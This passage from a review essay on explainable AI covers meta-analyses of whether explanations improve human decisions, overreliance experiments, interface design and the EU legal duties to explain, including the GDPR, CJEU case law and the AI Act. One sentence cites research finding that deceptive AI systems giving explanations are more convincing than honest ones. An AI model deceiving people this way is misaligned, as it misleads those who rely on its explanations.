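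Even that benefit may be overstated. Haag rated each experiment's risk of bias, looking for problems such as researchers not reporting how they assigned people to groups, or excluding participants afterwards. The risk was low in 17 experiments, raised some concerns in 12 and was high in 4. Explanations improved on AI alone by 0.05 in the low-risk group, with an interval of −0.04 to 0.14, by 0.11 in the middle group and by 0.28 in the high-risk group. Without the high-risk experiments, the overall effect was 0.07, with an interval that included zero (−0.01 to 0.15). When the comparison was with no support instead of AI alone, the low-risk experiments had the larger effect, 0.62 against 0.37, although the difference could be due to chance.

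Haag also compared types of explanation:

| Type of explanation | Effect compared with AI alone | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Similar past cases | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Counterfactual | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

Only feature attribution has an interval above zero, but this does not show that it is the best type. The intervals overlap widely, and a test for differences between the types found no significant difference (p = 0.49). Haag suspects that how well an explanation fits the task matters more than its type. For example, counterfactuals might help someone exploring what a model does but only slow down someone who has to classify cases quickly. The meta-analysis could not test this.

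An earlier meta-analysis by Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, reached a similar estimate from only nine articles. It put the advantage of AI with explanations at 0.59 over no support and at 0.07 (interval −0.15 to 0.30) over AI without them. It found no significant effect of explanations, whereas Haag reported a small positive one, but the two estimates are almost the same. Haag's larger sample mainly narrowed the interval. Schemmer and colleagues also calculated that the true effect in a new experiment might lie anywhere from −0.59 to 0.74, so a developer could not have predicted from their results whether explanations would help or harm.

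The two analyses also define "explanation" differently. Schemmer and colleagues counted some displays of the AI's confidence as explanations, while Haag treated advice with a confidence score as advice without an explanation.

### Teams of people and AI

A person with AI advice can do better than the person alone and still do worse than the AI alone, as both loan officers did in the example. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) made these comparisons using 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI beat people alone by 0.64 but fell short of the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.23. Whether the AI gave explanations made no significant difference. The researchers suggested that the field should put less effort into explanations and more into how people and AI divide the work.

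Whether the person or the AI was better at the task mattered more. People and AI together did better than either alone when the person was better, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment in which the AI was 73% accurate on two tasks. People classified birds correctly 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. They spotted fake hotel reviews only 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to follow it every time. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who know a task well are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If this is right, an explanation would have to supply some of the knowledge that weaker participants lack in order to help them.

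Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated their analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers. Again, combinations of people and AI beat people alone, by 0.53, but fell short of the better of the two working alone, by 0.35. This time, however, experiments in which the AI gave an explanation showed larger gains over people alone.

That finding does not contradict Haag's, because it comes from comparing different experiments. Those with explanations may also have used better AI systems or easier tasks, and the researchers treat the link as a hypothesis to test. Comparing the results with those of people working without AI also doesn't isolate what an explanation adds. If the AI is usually right, an explanation that merely persuades people to follow its advice will raise their accuracy, even if they get no better at spotting its mistakes.

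### Experiments with loans, cars and patients

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, used the task closest to the loan officer's. They divided 288 online participants into six groups and asked each person to decide eight loan applications, after eight practice cases with feedback. One group had no AI. Another saw the AI's prediction, its confidence and its overall accuracy. The other four saw the same information plus one type of explanation: similar cases, SHAP values, a rule or counterfactuals. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Cau and Spano say that counterfactuals improved accuracy, but the result (p = 0.015) missed their threshold of 0.01, and direct comparisons between groups showed no difference. Participants also found counterfactuals harder to understand than the other types, so ratings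 of understanding would have counted against the type that looked most promising for accuracy.

The lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that explanations have no effect, because each group had only about 48 people. By the usual standards (80% power at a 5% significance level), an experiment would need roughly 1,900 people in each of two groups to detect an effect as small as Haag's 0.09. Single experiments can detect large effects or suggest how explanations work, but few are big enough to settle whether explanations help on average.

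*Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) proposes how explanations could increase overreliance. The researchers asked 200 online participants to judge whether 12 used cars were worth more than $15,000. Everyone got AI advice, and about half also saw SHAP values. The model was 98% accurate, but the researchers altered some of its input data so that only half of its recommendations were right. They then counted how often participants switched from a right answer to wrong advice (harmful switches) and from a wrong answer to right advice (helpful switches).

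Participants who saw explanations found the AI more transparent. Those who found it more transparent also thought it more competent and held it more responsible for the outcome, and both beliefs were associated with more harmful switches. But when Matschak and colleagues controlled for these beliefs, greater transparency was associated with fewer harmful switches. They conclude that explanations can help people scrutinise advice while also giving them reasons to stop scrutinising it. In their data, the increase in harmful switches associated with the two beliefs outweighed the decrease associated with transparency itself. They found no comparable pattern for helpful switches.

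The evidence for this mechanism is weaker than it looks. The researchers randomly assigned only the explanations. They measured transparency, trust and responsibility with a survey after the task, so some people may have formed these beliefs because they had followed the advice. The simple correlation between seeing explanations and making harmful switches was also modest, at 0.105, or about 0.3 extra harmful switches per person over 12 cars. A difference that small could easily be due to chance in a sample of 200.

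Explanations can also lead people to follow correct advice more often without clearly changing how often they follow wrong advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment with explanations in ordinary language. Participants followed correct advice 74.6% of the time with explanations and 69.9% without. They overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers warn against taking this as evidence that explanations helped people tell correct advice from wrong.

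There is less evidence that explanations reduce overreliance. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, describes an experiment in which clinicians received both right and wrong recommendations. Those who saw explanations did better overall at accepting the right ones and rejecting the wrong ones than those who saw none. Because this score combines the two, it does not show how much of the gain came from rejecting wrong advice. The review cites the same experiment as one of three in which clinicians' reliance on AI was linked to overreliance or related biases, particularly when explanations seemed very reassuring or time was short.

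Raees and Papangelis found in their review that deductive explanations, which apply a stated rule to the case, improved appropriate reliance, while explanations based on similar cases or feature attribution had no effect. Several other measures that worked, such as making people think before they see the advice, change the interaction more than the content of the explanation.

Reviews of medical imaging are more positive. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports that 23 of 34 studies that measured clinical decisions found better diagnostic performance, and 4 found no significant change in accuracy. In one study, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9% with example-based explanations. In another, accuracy in neurosurgical diagnosis rose from 82.5% to 88.5% with AI assistance that included explanations. In one of the studies that found no significant change,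 emergency physicians did not change their diagnoses when they received AI predictions. Many of these studies compared clinicians before and after they received AI support, so they again cannot separate the effect of the explanation from that of the advice. Counting positive studies also ignores effect size and the quality of each study's design.

Clinicians' trust or confidence rose in 24 of 33 assessments in the imaging review, but greater trust helps patients only if the advice is reliable. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* quotes researchers who argue that rigorous validation of a model is a more direct way to achieve what people want from explanations. Validation can show how often a model is wrong about certain kinds of patient, but not whether it is wrong about a particular patient, which a local explanation should help a doctor judge.

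### Why people miss the AI's mistakes

An explanation describes how the model reached its recommendation, but the officer needs to know whether the recommendation is right. If the chart shows that a recent change of address counted against the applicant, an officer who knows the address is out of date can correct the error. If the record is accurate but the recommendation is still wrong, a faithful chart may look as sensible as it would for a good recommendation.

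People also have to read an explanation for it to help them. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked online participants to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out. They analysed data from 283 people, most of whom saw explanations. One explanation contained a hidden instruction to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of the participants shown that explanation did not follow the instruction. In 44.8% of cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's advice.

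Spillner and colleagues first thought this meant participants were not trying. But accuracy rose from 65.5% before the advice to 72.3% after it, and people who decided quickly did no worse than people who decided slowly. The researchers concluded that they had designed the hidden test badly. It appeared in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with every participant's first answer, so nobody had much reason to read on. Across the experiment, participants spent only about half as long on the advice when the AI agreed with them. This saves time, but it means people are least likely to read an explanation when they and the AI have made the same mistake.

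Participants may also need practice. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. Only ten included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. With explanations but without this feedback, people and AI together did worse by 0.31 than the better of the two alone. With both, they did better by 0.30, although the interval (−0.18 to 0.48) included zero. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

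These results suggest that people can learn what an explanation looks like when the AI is wrong, provided they get feedback on when it is wrong. The evidence is correlational because no experiment varied only the feedback. It is also limited, since only 24 results combined explanations with feedback. Still, Haag's small average may not be a limit on what explanations can do, because most participants had no chance to learn how to use them.

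Banks would find it hard to provide such feedback. A loan officer may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and never learns whether an applicant she refused would have repaid. Berger and colleagues expect little learning where feedback is delayed or noisy. A bank could train officers on old loans with known outcomes, but they would still learn little about refused applicants.

### How far the results carry

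Few papers on explainable AI include a study with people. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, worked with a librarian to collect 18,254 papers on explainability and interpretability. Of these, 253 used terms suggesting a human evaluation, and 128 (0.7% of the total) contained a human study. The count depends on search terms, so it may miss some studies, but even several times as many would be a small share. Many studies with people also can't show whether explanations help, because they have no control group that worked without explanations. Haag rejected 82 otherwise relevant reports for this reason.

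The people in these experiments differ from those who would use the systems at work. In Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 of the 22 experiments used lay participants or crowd workers, and seven simulated the AI. Loan officers know more about credit than online volunteers, which could help them notice a bad reason. They also face real consequences, but higher stakes may not make people more careful. In Johnson's experiment, participants with more at stake took longer over each case but still followed more wrong advice. However, the sample was small, and a bonus of a few pounds is very different from responsibility for a patient or a borrower.

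The tasks are narrow too. Haag's analysis covers choices between two options with one correct answer, and it measures only accuracy. It would not show whether an explanation saved time, taught an officer something about credit or helped her justify a refusal to the applicant. Experiments on advice-taking also do not test whether an explanation helps the applicant challenge that refusal. Researchers usually keep an explanation's appearance and timing constant, although displaying the same content differently might change the result.

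Many of the experiments in these meta-analyses used models that are now several years old. Better models could change the balance between following and checking advice. When an AI system is rarely wrong, people become more accurate by following it more often, but its remaining mistakes are harder to find, and participants in an experiment see fewer of them. In the *AutoAnalysis* results for generative AI, people working with AI still did worse on average than whichever of the two did better alone, which suggests that better models have not removed the basic problem.

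Engineers would also want to know whether the validity of the explanations made a difference, but Haag could not examine this because most of the studies did not report it. When an explanation fails to improve decisions, researchers therefore often cannot tell whether it misdescribed the model or described it accurately to someone who could not use the information. Nearly all of the studies also used post-hoc explanations, so they provide little evidence about the interpretable models that Rudin recommends.

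## How much depends on how an explanation is shown?

A bank can present the same SHAP values as a chart, a sentence or a conversation, and can show them before or after the loan officer has formed an opinion. Each choice could change whether she looks at the explanation, what she understands from it and whether she follows the advice. To test whether the interface itself matters, researchers have to change the presentation while keeping the computed explanation the same, or vary the two independently.

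### Which facts, and how much detail

Designers first have to choose which of the computed facts to show. The lender in the earlier example could give its applicant a point counterfactual, which says that an income of $70,000 would have been enough. It could also give him an interval counterfactual, which says that any income of $70,000 or more would have been enough, so he doesn't have to guess whether a higher income would also work. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compared both kinds with feature importance scores and with no explanation, and displayed the explanations as sentences, tables or graphics so that the result would not depend on one style. Only the interval counterfactuals significantly improved people's understanding of the model and their trust in it, as measured by their behaviour. Designers cannot make this improvement alone, because someone has to check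 that the model gives the same answer across the whole interval.

More detail can reduce trust. *Do explanations increase the effectiveness of AI-crowd generated fake news warnings?* (2021) describes Kizilcec's experiment with an algorithm that graded students' work. Explaining the grading procedure tended to raise trust, but adding the details of the calculation lowered it. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), which studied software agents that act on explicit beliefs and goals, found that full explanations led to less trust than no explanation, even though the system deserved trust. Contrastive explanations, which explain why the agent did one thing rather than another, led to more trust than full ones, but participants did not consistently prefer them. The researchers suspect that long or complex explanations undermine confidence. However, lower trust is bad only if the system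 is reliable, and an officer who loses trust after seeing a flawed calculation has learned something useful.

Designers can also split up the advice itself. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* compared participants who saw one combined recommendation with participants who saw separate advice for each type of data. Those who saw separate advice were less likely to override the AI when it was wrong.

### Text or graphics

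One experiment tested three explanation techniques, each in two formats. The researchers asked 280 online participants to predict either a defendant's risk of reoffending or a person's risk of obesity, with advice from an AI model. Each task had seven groups of 20 people. One group saw no explanation, and each of the others saw a feature attribution, a rule or a counterfactual, shown as either a bar graphic or a bulleted list. Participants then picked the inputs they thought the model had used.

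The technique had a large effect on precision, the share of the inputs people chose that the explanation also named. In the obesity task, median precision was 0.9 with rules, above 0.5 with feature attributions and about 0.3 with counterfactuals, which was no better than with no explanation. This measure puts counterfactuals at a disadvantage, because they name few inputs and people have to guess the rest. The format had no significant effect on precision in either task.

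Format did affect other outcomes, but only in the obesity task. Graphics increased people's confidence in their own predictions. Text helped people identify more of the inputs named in attributions and rules, while graphics helped them identify more of those named in counterfactuals. These results are tentative because each group had only 20 people and there were many statistical tests. People's ratings of their own understanding were unrelated to how well they identified the inputs, so a designer who relied on ratings could have picked the wrong format.

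In *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP*, Collaris, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested three common charts that display the same numbers. For our refused applicant, a bar chart would show −2 for income, −3 for credit use and −6 for history. A waterfall plot would start at the average applicant's score of 15 and step down by these amounts to 4. A force plot would put the bars end to end on a single line, with positive and negative contributions pointing in opposite directions.

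In the first experiment, 267 people each saw two of these graphics, which explained predicted house prices, and answered nine questions about each. The questions covered which inputs mattered most, whether they raised or lowered the price, and how their effects added up. People did about equally well with bar charts and waterfall plots, although waterfall plots are designed to show how effects add up. The force plot roughly halved the odds of a correct answer to the basic questions about importance. This disadvantage disappeared when people saw the force plot second, so they may have learned from the first graphic.

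Collaris and colleagues then redesigned the waterfall and force plots to follow more familiar conventions, such as reading from top to bottom, and tested them on another 279 people. Scores barely changed. Across both experiments, people who said they knew more about AI found the graphics more informative but scored slightly lower.

Other comparisons also suggest that the choice between reasonable formats matters less than designers might expect. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) compared visual, rule-based and written explanations with no explanation, and found that having an explanation made a difference but its format did not. Combining formats may help more than choosing between them. In *Understanding the Role of Explanation Modality in AI-assisted Decision-making* (Robbemond, Inel and Gadiraju, 2022), people performed better with graphics plus text or audio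 than with graphics alone.

Adding text also makes people feel better informed. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people explanation charts with and without commentary that a language model wrote from the image. The commentary raised ratings of understanding by 0.35 points and ratings of trust by 0.26 points on five-point scales. Ratings rose most among people with the least experience of such charts. The researchers did not test whether participants understood the charts better or could tell when the model was wrong.

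### Deciding before seeing the advice

An officer who sees the AI's recommendation first may start from it and look only for reasons to agree. If she has to record her own decision first, she can see any disagreement, which gives her a reason to read the explanation. Researchers call such measures cognitive forcing because they interrupt automatic acceptance. Other versions make people wait for the advice or ask them why it might be wrong.

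*AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises research in which cognitive forcing reduced uncritical acceptance more reliably than explanations did, at least for single decisions. It also describes an experiment with 373 people on the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. In that experiment, three forcing measures did not reduce the bias caused by AI recommendations, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that in earlier research, people often found the most effective forcing measures frustrating or cumbersome. A bank that judged its interface by staff satisfaction might therefore remove the feature that prevented the most mistakes.

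Deciding before seeing an AI's suggestion does not prevent overreliance. Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, had 108 people answer 20 questions about meals for people with diabetes, first alone and then with AI suggestions. When the AI was wrong, participants abandoned 94 of the 203 answers they had originally got right. Because everyone answered alone first, the experiment cannot show whether doing so reduced overreliance.

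Prompts to think harder did not clearly help either. In one of Chen and colleagues' groups, the AI asked participants questions to help them reflect on its suggestions, but their accuracy did not significantly improve. Each group had only 18 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. *First Impressions* (2026) cites a more positive result, in which explanations combined with guided reflection reduced overreliance and improved accuracy in predicting diabetes.

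The effort of checking may explain some of these differences. *AI Watchdog* describes five studies with a total of 731 participants, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the advice took less effort than solving the task alone. Designers can reduce that effort without changing the explanation. If an old address counted against an applicant, the screen could show it next to the address on the application form, so that the officer would see the discrepancy without searching the file.

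### Always, on request or only when needed

A permanent display adds to what officers have to read, and they may learn to ignore it. Showing explanations on request avoids this, but it relies on officers noticing when they need one. Spillner and colleagues found that people spend less time on advice that agrees with their first answer, so an officer who has made the same mistake as the AI seems unlikely to ask for an explanation.

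*Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes a third approach, in which the system shows supporting explanations only when the user's trust is low. The idea is that an officer who is about to reject good advice needs reasons to consider it, while one who already trusts the AI may accept a plausible text without checking it. Its hypothesis is that this timing reduces underreliance without an equal increase in overreliance. To use it, a bank would have to estimate each officer's trust from moment to moment. The officer would also see arguments for the AI's advice just when she doubted it, even if the advice was wrong.

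### Static displays and conversations

Zhang, An and colleagues (2025) say in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* that most explanations are static. People who explain things to each other usually take questions, so a conversation might help users find the facts they need. He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) tested this on loan decisions in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*. They divided 306 online participants into five groups of about 61. Each participant judged ten applications alone and then saw advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time.

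One group received only the advice. The other four groups could use the same five explanation methods, including SHAP values, counterfactuals and a what-if tool that ran the model on an altered application. The first of these four opened the methods from a dashboard, and the second chose questions from menus in a chat. The third used a similar chat that also referred to the factors participants had named in their first decision. The fourth typed questions to an assistant powered by the language model GPT-4. The table shows group averages.

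| Interface | Agreed with the AI | Switched from a wrong answer to right advice | Kept a right answer against wrong advice | Accuracy | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 74% | 35% | 57% | 62% | 22 |
| Dashboard | 86% | 50% | 29% | 65% | 34 |
| Menu-based chat | 89% | 60% | 23% | 67% | 52 |
| Chat with the user's own factors | 85% | 52% | 26% | 64% | 45 |
| Language-model chat | 89% | 48% | 11% | 63% | 62 |

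Adding explanations made the largest difference. When the advice was wrong, people with the dashboard kept their right answers about half as often as people who saw only the advice. The menu-based chat did not differ significantly from the dashboard, so there is little evidence that the conversational form itself increased overreliance. But people with the language model kept only 11% of their right answers in such cases, significantly fewer than with the dashboard. They were also significantly worse than the other groups with explanations at identifying the inputs that most influenced the model's output. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the five groups, and every group did worse than the AI alone.

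He and colleagues suggest that the interfaces created an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand something in more detail than they do. They also conclude that chat improved understanding compared with the dashboard, but their tests found no significant difference. The result for the language model also needs some caution, because the assistant wrote its own text about the computed explanations, so this group saw different content as well as a different interface. Each person also saw only about three wrong recommendations, since the recommendations were 70% accurate over ten applications.

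The language-model group spent the most time and rejected wrong advice least often, which suggests that time spent with an explanation is a poor measure of scrutiny. Interaction may still help people who want to understand a system. In an online experiment with 199 people, interactive explanations of a university admissions algorithm improved comprehension scores but took longer to use. Participants did not have to judge whether a particular recommendation was right.

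### Showing uncertainty

A loan officer can judge how likely a recommendation is to be right more directly from the model's stated confidence than from a list of reasons. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of experiments, cites evidence that confidence scores can help people learn where an AI tends to make mistakes. It also describes a system that allocated people's time according to the AI's confidence. This improved the joint performance of people and the AI when the AI was both unsure and wrong.

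In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the 18 people who saw confidence levels became significantly more accurate, while their trust in the AI did not significantly change. This would be a good result if it held up in a larger sample, because the aim is to make trust more selective. But the benefit depends on the scores being accurate. If a bank's model reports 95% confidence but is right only 70% of the time, showing the score will encourage officers to follow bad advice.

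Confidence in a recommendation also differs from confidence in its explanation, since LIME's ranking of factors can change from one run to the next. A chart could show this variation as a range on each bar, so that the officer would not read too much into a small difference between two factors.

### Explanations without content

In 1978, the psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues found that people would grant a small favour for a reason that contained no information, such as letting someone use a photocopier first "because I have to make copies". Researchers call such reasons placebic, after placebo pills. When the favour was larger, only real reasons helped, which suggests that people had not been paying attention when little was at stake.

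Eiband and colleagues later tried this with a system that recommended healthy choices. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) report in *Beyond Satisfaction* that explanations raised users' trust in the system, and that empty explanations raised it as much as real ones. Simply giving an explanation can therefore lead users to think the system has good reasons, whatever the explanation contains.

Later results are mixed. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) found no case in which explanations, whether meaningful or random, raised self-reported trust. Participants did not trust a very inaccurate classifier, whatever explanation it gave. Shymanski and colleagues also cite two experiments with empty explanations. In one, the explanations increased trust only if people thought a human had written them. In the other, they strongly increased agreement with an AI. Empty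 explanations may be most persuasive when people cannot easily see how often the system is wrong, as in lending.

Shymanski and colleagues also tested what people learned, by asking 189 people to choose the best ages at which to claim US Social Security pensions. After each of ten practice cases, everyone saw the right answer. One group also received useful explanations, another received empty explanations that added nothing new, and a third received none. All three groups then completed ten more cases without help. People rated the useful and empty explanations as equally satisfying, but those given useful ones made smaller errors than those given empty ones. The group given useful explanations also earned larger bonuses for accuracy than either of the other groups, while the group given empty explanations did no better than the group given none.

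*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap, using language models in place of human readers. The models judged forecasts of a household's electricity use, with or without a fluent written account of the SHAP values. The text did not improve accuracy on any of five tasks, and in one it made the models less likely to flag forecasts based on abnormal data. The researchers attribute the text's effect on confidence to its presence rather than its content, but the evidence on confidence is uneven. In the first task, the text did not significantly increase confidence beyond the figures it described. Human readers may also react differently.

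### Can good design rescue a poor explanation?

Good design can make an accurate explanation useful when people would otherwise misread or ignore it. A designer can replace a confusing force plot with a bar chart, or show a discrepancy where the officer will notice it. Without such changes, a faithful explanation may have no effect, because people often barely look at it.

Design cannot correct an explanation that misdescribes the model, and it may increase the harm. Suppose a bank sends 100 refused applicants a letter that gives the wrong reason. If a designer rewrites the letter so that 90 of them understand it instead of 40, 50 more people may try to fix the wrong problem. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) points to a similar danger, although it concerns false claims about the world rather than false accounts of a model.

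Even an accurate explanation can mislead if it looks simple. Researchers who compared four types of explanation found that people were especially likely to misinterpret the ones they understood most easily, such as feature importance. People drew conclusions that the explanations did not cover and were overconfident in them. A clear chart may therefore need a plain statement of what it leaves out, such as whether a higher income alone would change the result.

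Interfaces that let people query the model are a partial exception. If a chart shows an applicant's income as the reason for a rejection, but a what-if tool shows that a higher income would not change the result, the officer has a reason to question the chart or her reading of it. The tool can expose the problem because it computes new facts about the model, so it is an explanation method as well as an interface. Officers still have to use it and draw the right conclusion. In the study by He and colleagues, most participants had such a tool and still followed wrong advice.

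Designers therefore need to test their interfaces with the people who will use them, but this seems to be uncommon. *Explanation User Interfaces* describes user-centred design as relatively underexplored in XAI, and cites several studies that found most work in the field relied on researchers' intuitions about what makes a good explanation. Zhang and colleagues searched eight databases and found 100 relevant user studies, while Suh and colleagues collected more than 18,000 papers on explainability.

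Intuition is a weak substitute for these tests. Collaris and colleagues expected the more complex graphics to work better than bar charts, and He and colleagues expected conversation to make reliance more appropriate, but neither experiment supported the prediction. A satisfaction survey would not have been enough either, because participants in the study by Shymanski and colleagues were just as satisfied with explanations that taught them nothing.

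## What explanations does the law require, and from whom?

Designers can test an explanation on its readers only if they know who those readers are. When a law requires the explanation, its drafters have usually decided who the readers are, but their choice varies from law to law.

In the European Union, data protection law (the GDPR) puts the duty to explain on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use someone's personal data. The AI Act divides the duty between providers and deployers. In the United States, credit law puts it on lenders, while medical device law gives software developers a reason to explain their products to clinicians.

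| Rule | Who explains | To whom | When | What |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 13 and 14 | Controller | Person whose data it uses | Around the time it obtains the data | Existence, logic and likely consequences of automated decisions |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Controller | Same person | On request, normally within a month | How it actually used the person's data to reach the result |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Provider | Deployer | When supplying the system | How to interpret and use the output |
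| AI Act, Article 14 | Provider and deployer | Staff who oversee the system | During use | Capabilities, limits and the meaning of outputs |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer | Affected person | On request, with no stated deadline | The AI's role and the main elements of the decision |
| US Regulation B | Lender | Credit applicant | Usually within 30 days of a complete application | Specific principal reasons for refusal |
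| US medical device law | Software developer | Clinician | If the developer wants to avoid regulation as a device | The basis of each recommendation |

### The GDPR and a refused phone contract

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that software makes on its own, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still make such decisions if it needs them for a contract with the person, if a law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

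Article 22 does not mention explanations. Recital 71, in the preamble, mentions them, but recitals only guide interpretation and create no duties of their own. This was one reason for the early dispute over whether a right to explanation existed. The binding text is Article 15(1)(h), which lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted those words in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about a phone contract costing €10 a month. A mobile operator had turned down a customer, known as CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her not creditworthy. When she asked why, the agency told her it had given equal weight to certain socio-demographic data. It also sent her a score that suggested her credit standing was very good.

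An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough, but the agency provided nothing more, and the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling. A second court appointed an expert to work out what the agency had to tell CK. The expert's list included her data, the mathematical formula, the value the agency had assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to disclose scores it had calculated by the same rule over the surrounding year, so that CK could check all this.

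The CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a right to an explanation. The controller must explain, in a concise and intelligible form, the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. The judges derived this standard from the explanation's purpose, because people who do not understand the reasons for a decision cannot effectively give their view of it or contest it, as Article 22 allows.

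The CJEU ruled that a company cannot meet the standard by handing over a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm, or a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. A company also cannot use the complexity of its system as an excuse. The judges said the Austrian court could accept, for example, information on how far a change in CK's data would have led to a different result. This is close to the counterfactual explanation that Wachter and colleagues proposed eight years earlier.

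The lender in our earlier example could therefore tell its applicant that it used his income, credit use and credit history, and that an income of $70,000 would have been enough. The formula 2I − U + 3H is short, but most applicants would still need someone to explain what it means for their own figures.

The CJEU's requirements correspond to two criteria used to test explanations, faithfulness and intelligibility. A clear letter that gives the wrong reason fails because it does not describe the procedure actually applied. But the CJEU did not specify how accurate an approximation has to be, so a court would still have to decide whether a particular LIME or SHAP summary of a model describes the procedure closely enough.

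### Trade secrets and verification

Dun & Bradstreet argued that a trade secret protected it from saying more. The CJEU accepted that trade secrets can limit the right, but it did not let the company decide how much to disclose. A controller that considers information secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The same applies to information about other people, such as the comparison scores the expert wanted. An Austrian law generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret, and the CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exclusion.

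CK may therefore never see the secret part of the calculation, but an official or judge can compare it with what the company told her. This is slower than direct disclosure. The CJEU ruled more than five years after the first Austrian judgment, and the case then went back to Vienna.

Checking an explanation is also different from checking the data behind it. The CJEU pointed out that a separate part of Article 15 lets people see their personal data and check that it is correct. An applicant may be able to find an outdated address this way without learning anything about the model.

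### When a human makes the final decision

The GDPR's right to an explanation applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing. In the van loan example, an officer sees the model's recommendation and then decides. Article 22 probably does not apply if she examines the file and is free to disagree, but it still applies if she only confirms what is on the screen, because her involvement is too slight.

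The CJEU narrowed this gap in *SCHUFA Holding* (2023), a case about a German credit agency. It held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if the company that receives the score draws strongly on it. Without this ruling, the agency could say it had decided nothing, while the lender might not know how the agency had calculated the score. This is why CK could demand an explanation from Dun & Bradstreet, although it was the phone company that had refused her.

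Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR, including Article 22, as part of a package to simplify digital law. A draft from the Council, which represents national governments, appeared to drop the changes to Article 22, according to the digital rights network EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026) reported that the proposal was still before the Council and the European Parliament in July 2026.

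### What providers owe deployers under the AI Act

Fazlioglu (2026), in *EU AI Act*, describes the GDPR as a law about fundamental rights and the AI Act as a product safety regulation. Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act, for example, set requirements that the provider of a high-risk system must meet before selling it, when no applicant has yet been refused and there is no decision to explain.

Article 13 requires providers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions on matters such as the system's accuracy, its known risks and the oversight it needs. The instructions must describe any features that help explain the system's output. A bank that buys a credit model would use this information to train its officers and write its letters.

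Article 14 requires providers to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its capabilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, ignore or override that output, and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

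Neither article prescribes an explanation method or requires an explanation for every output. A provider could try to comply by using an interpretable model, adding SHAP charts, or providing good documentation and training. Article 14 describes what overseers should be able to do, so the best evidence of compliance would be a test of whether they can do it. A chart on the screen would be weak evidence, given how people used such tools in the loan experiment by He and colleagues.

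These requirements do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the AI Omnibus, postponed them in July 2026 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in the areas listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit, hiring and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

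The amendment may also weaken the requirements for regulated products. The Commission can now limit Articles 13 and 14, among others, where a product law already gives equal or better protection, and must specify these cases by 2 August 2027. Most of the Act, including Articles 13 and 14, no longer applies directly to machinery, and the Commission must write matching requirements into machinery law.

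### What deployers owe the people affected

Article 86 of the AI Act gives affected people their own right to an explanation. As the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* sets out, it applies when:

- a deployer makes a decision on the basis of output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than one used in critical infrastructure
- the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on the person
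- the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

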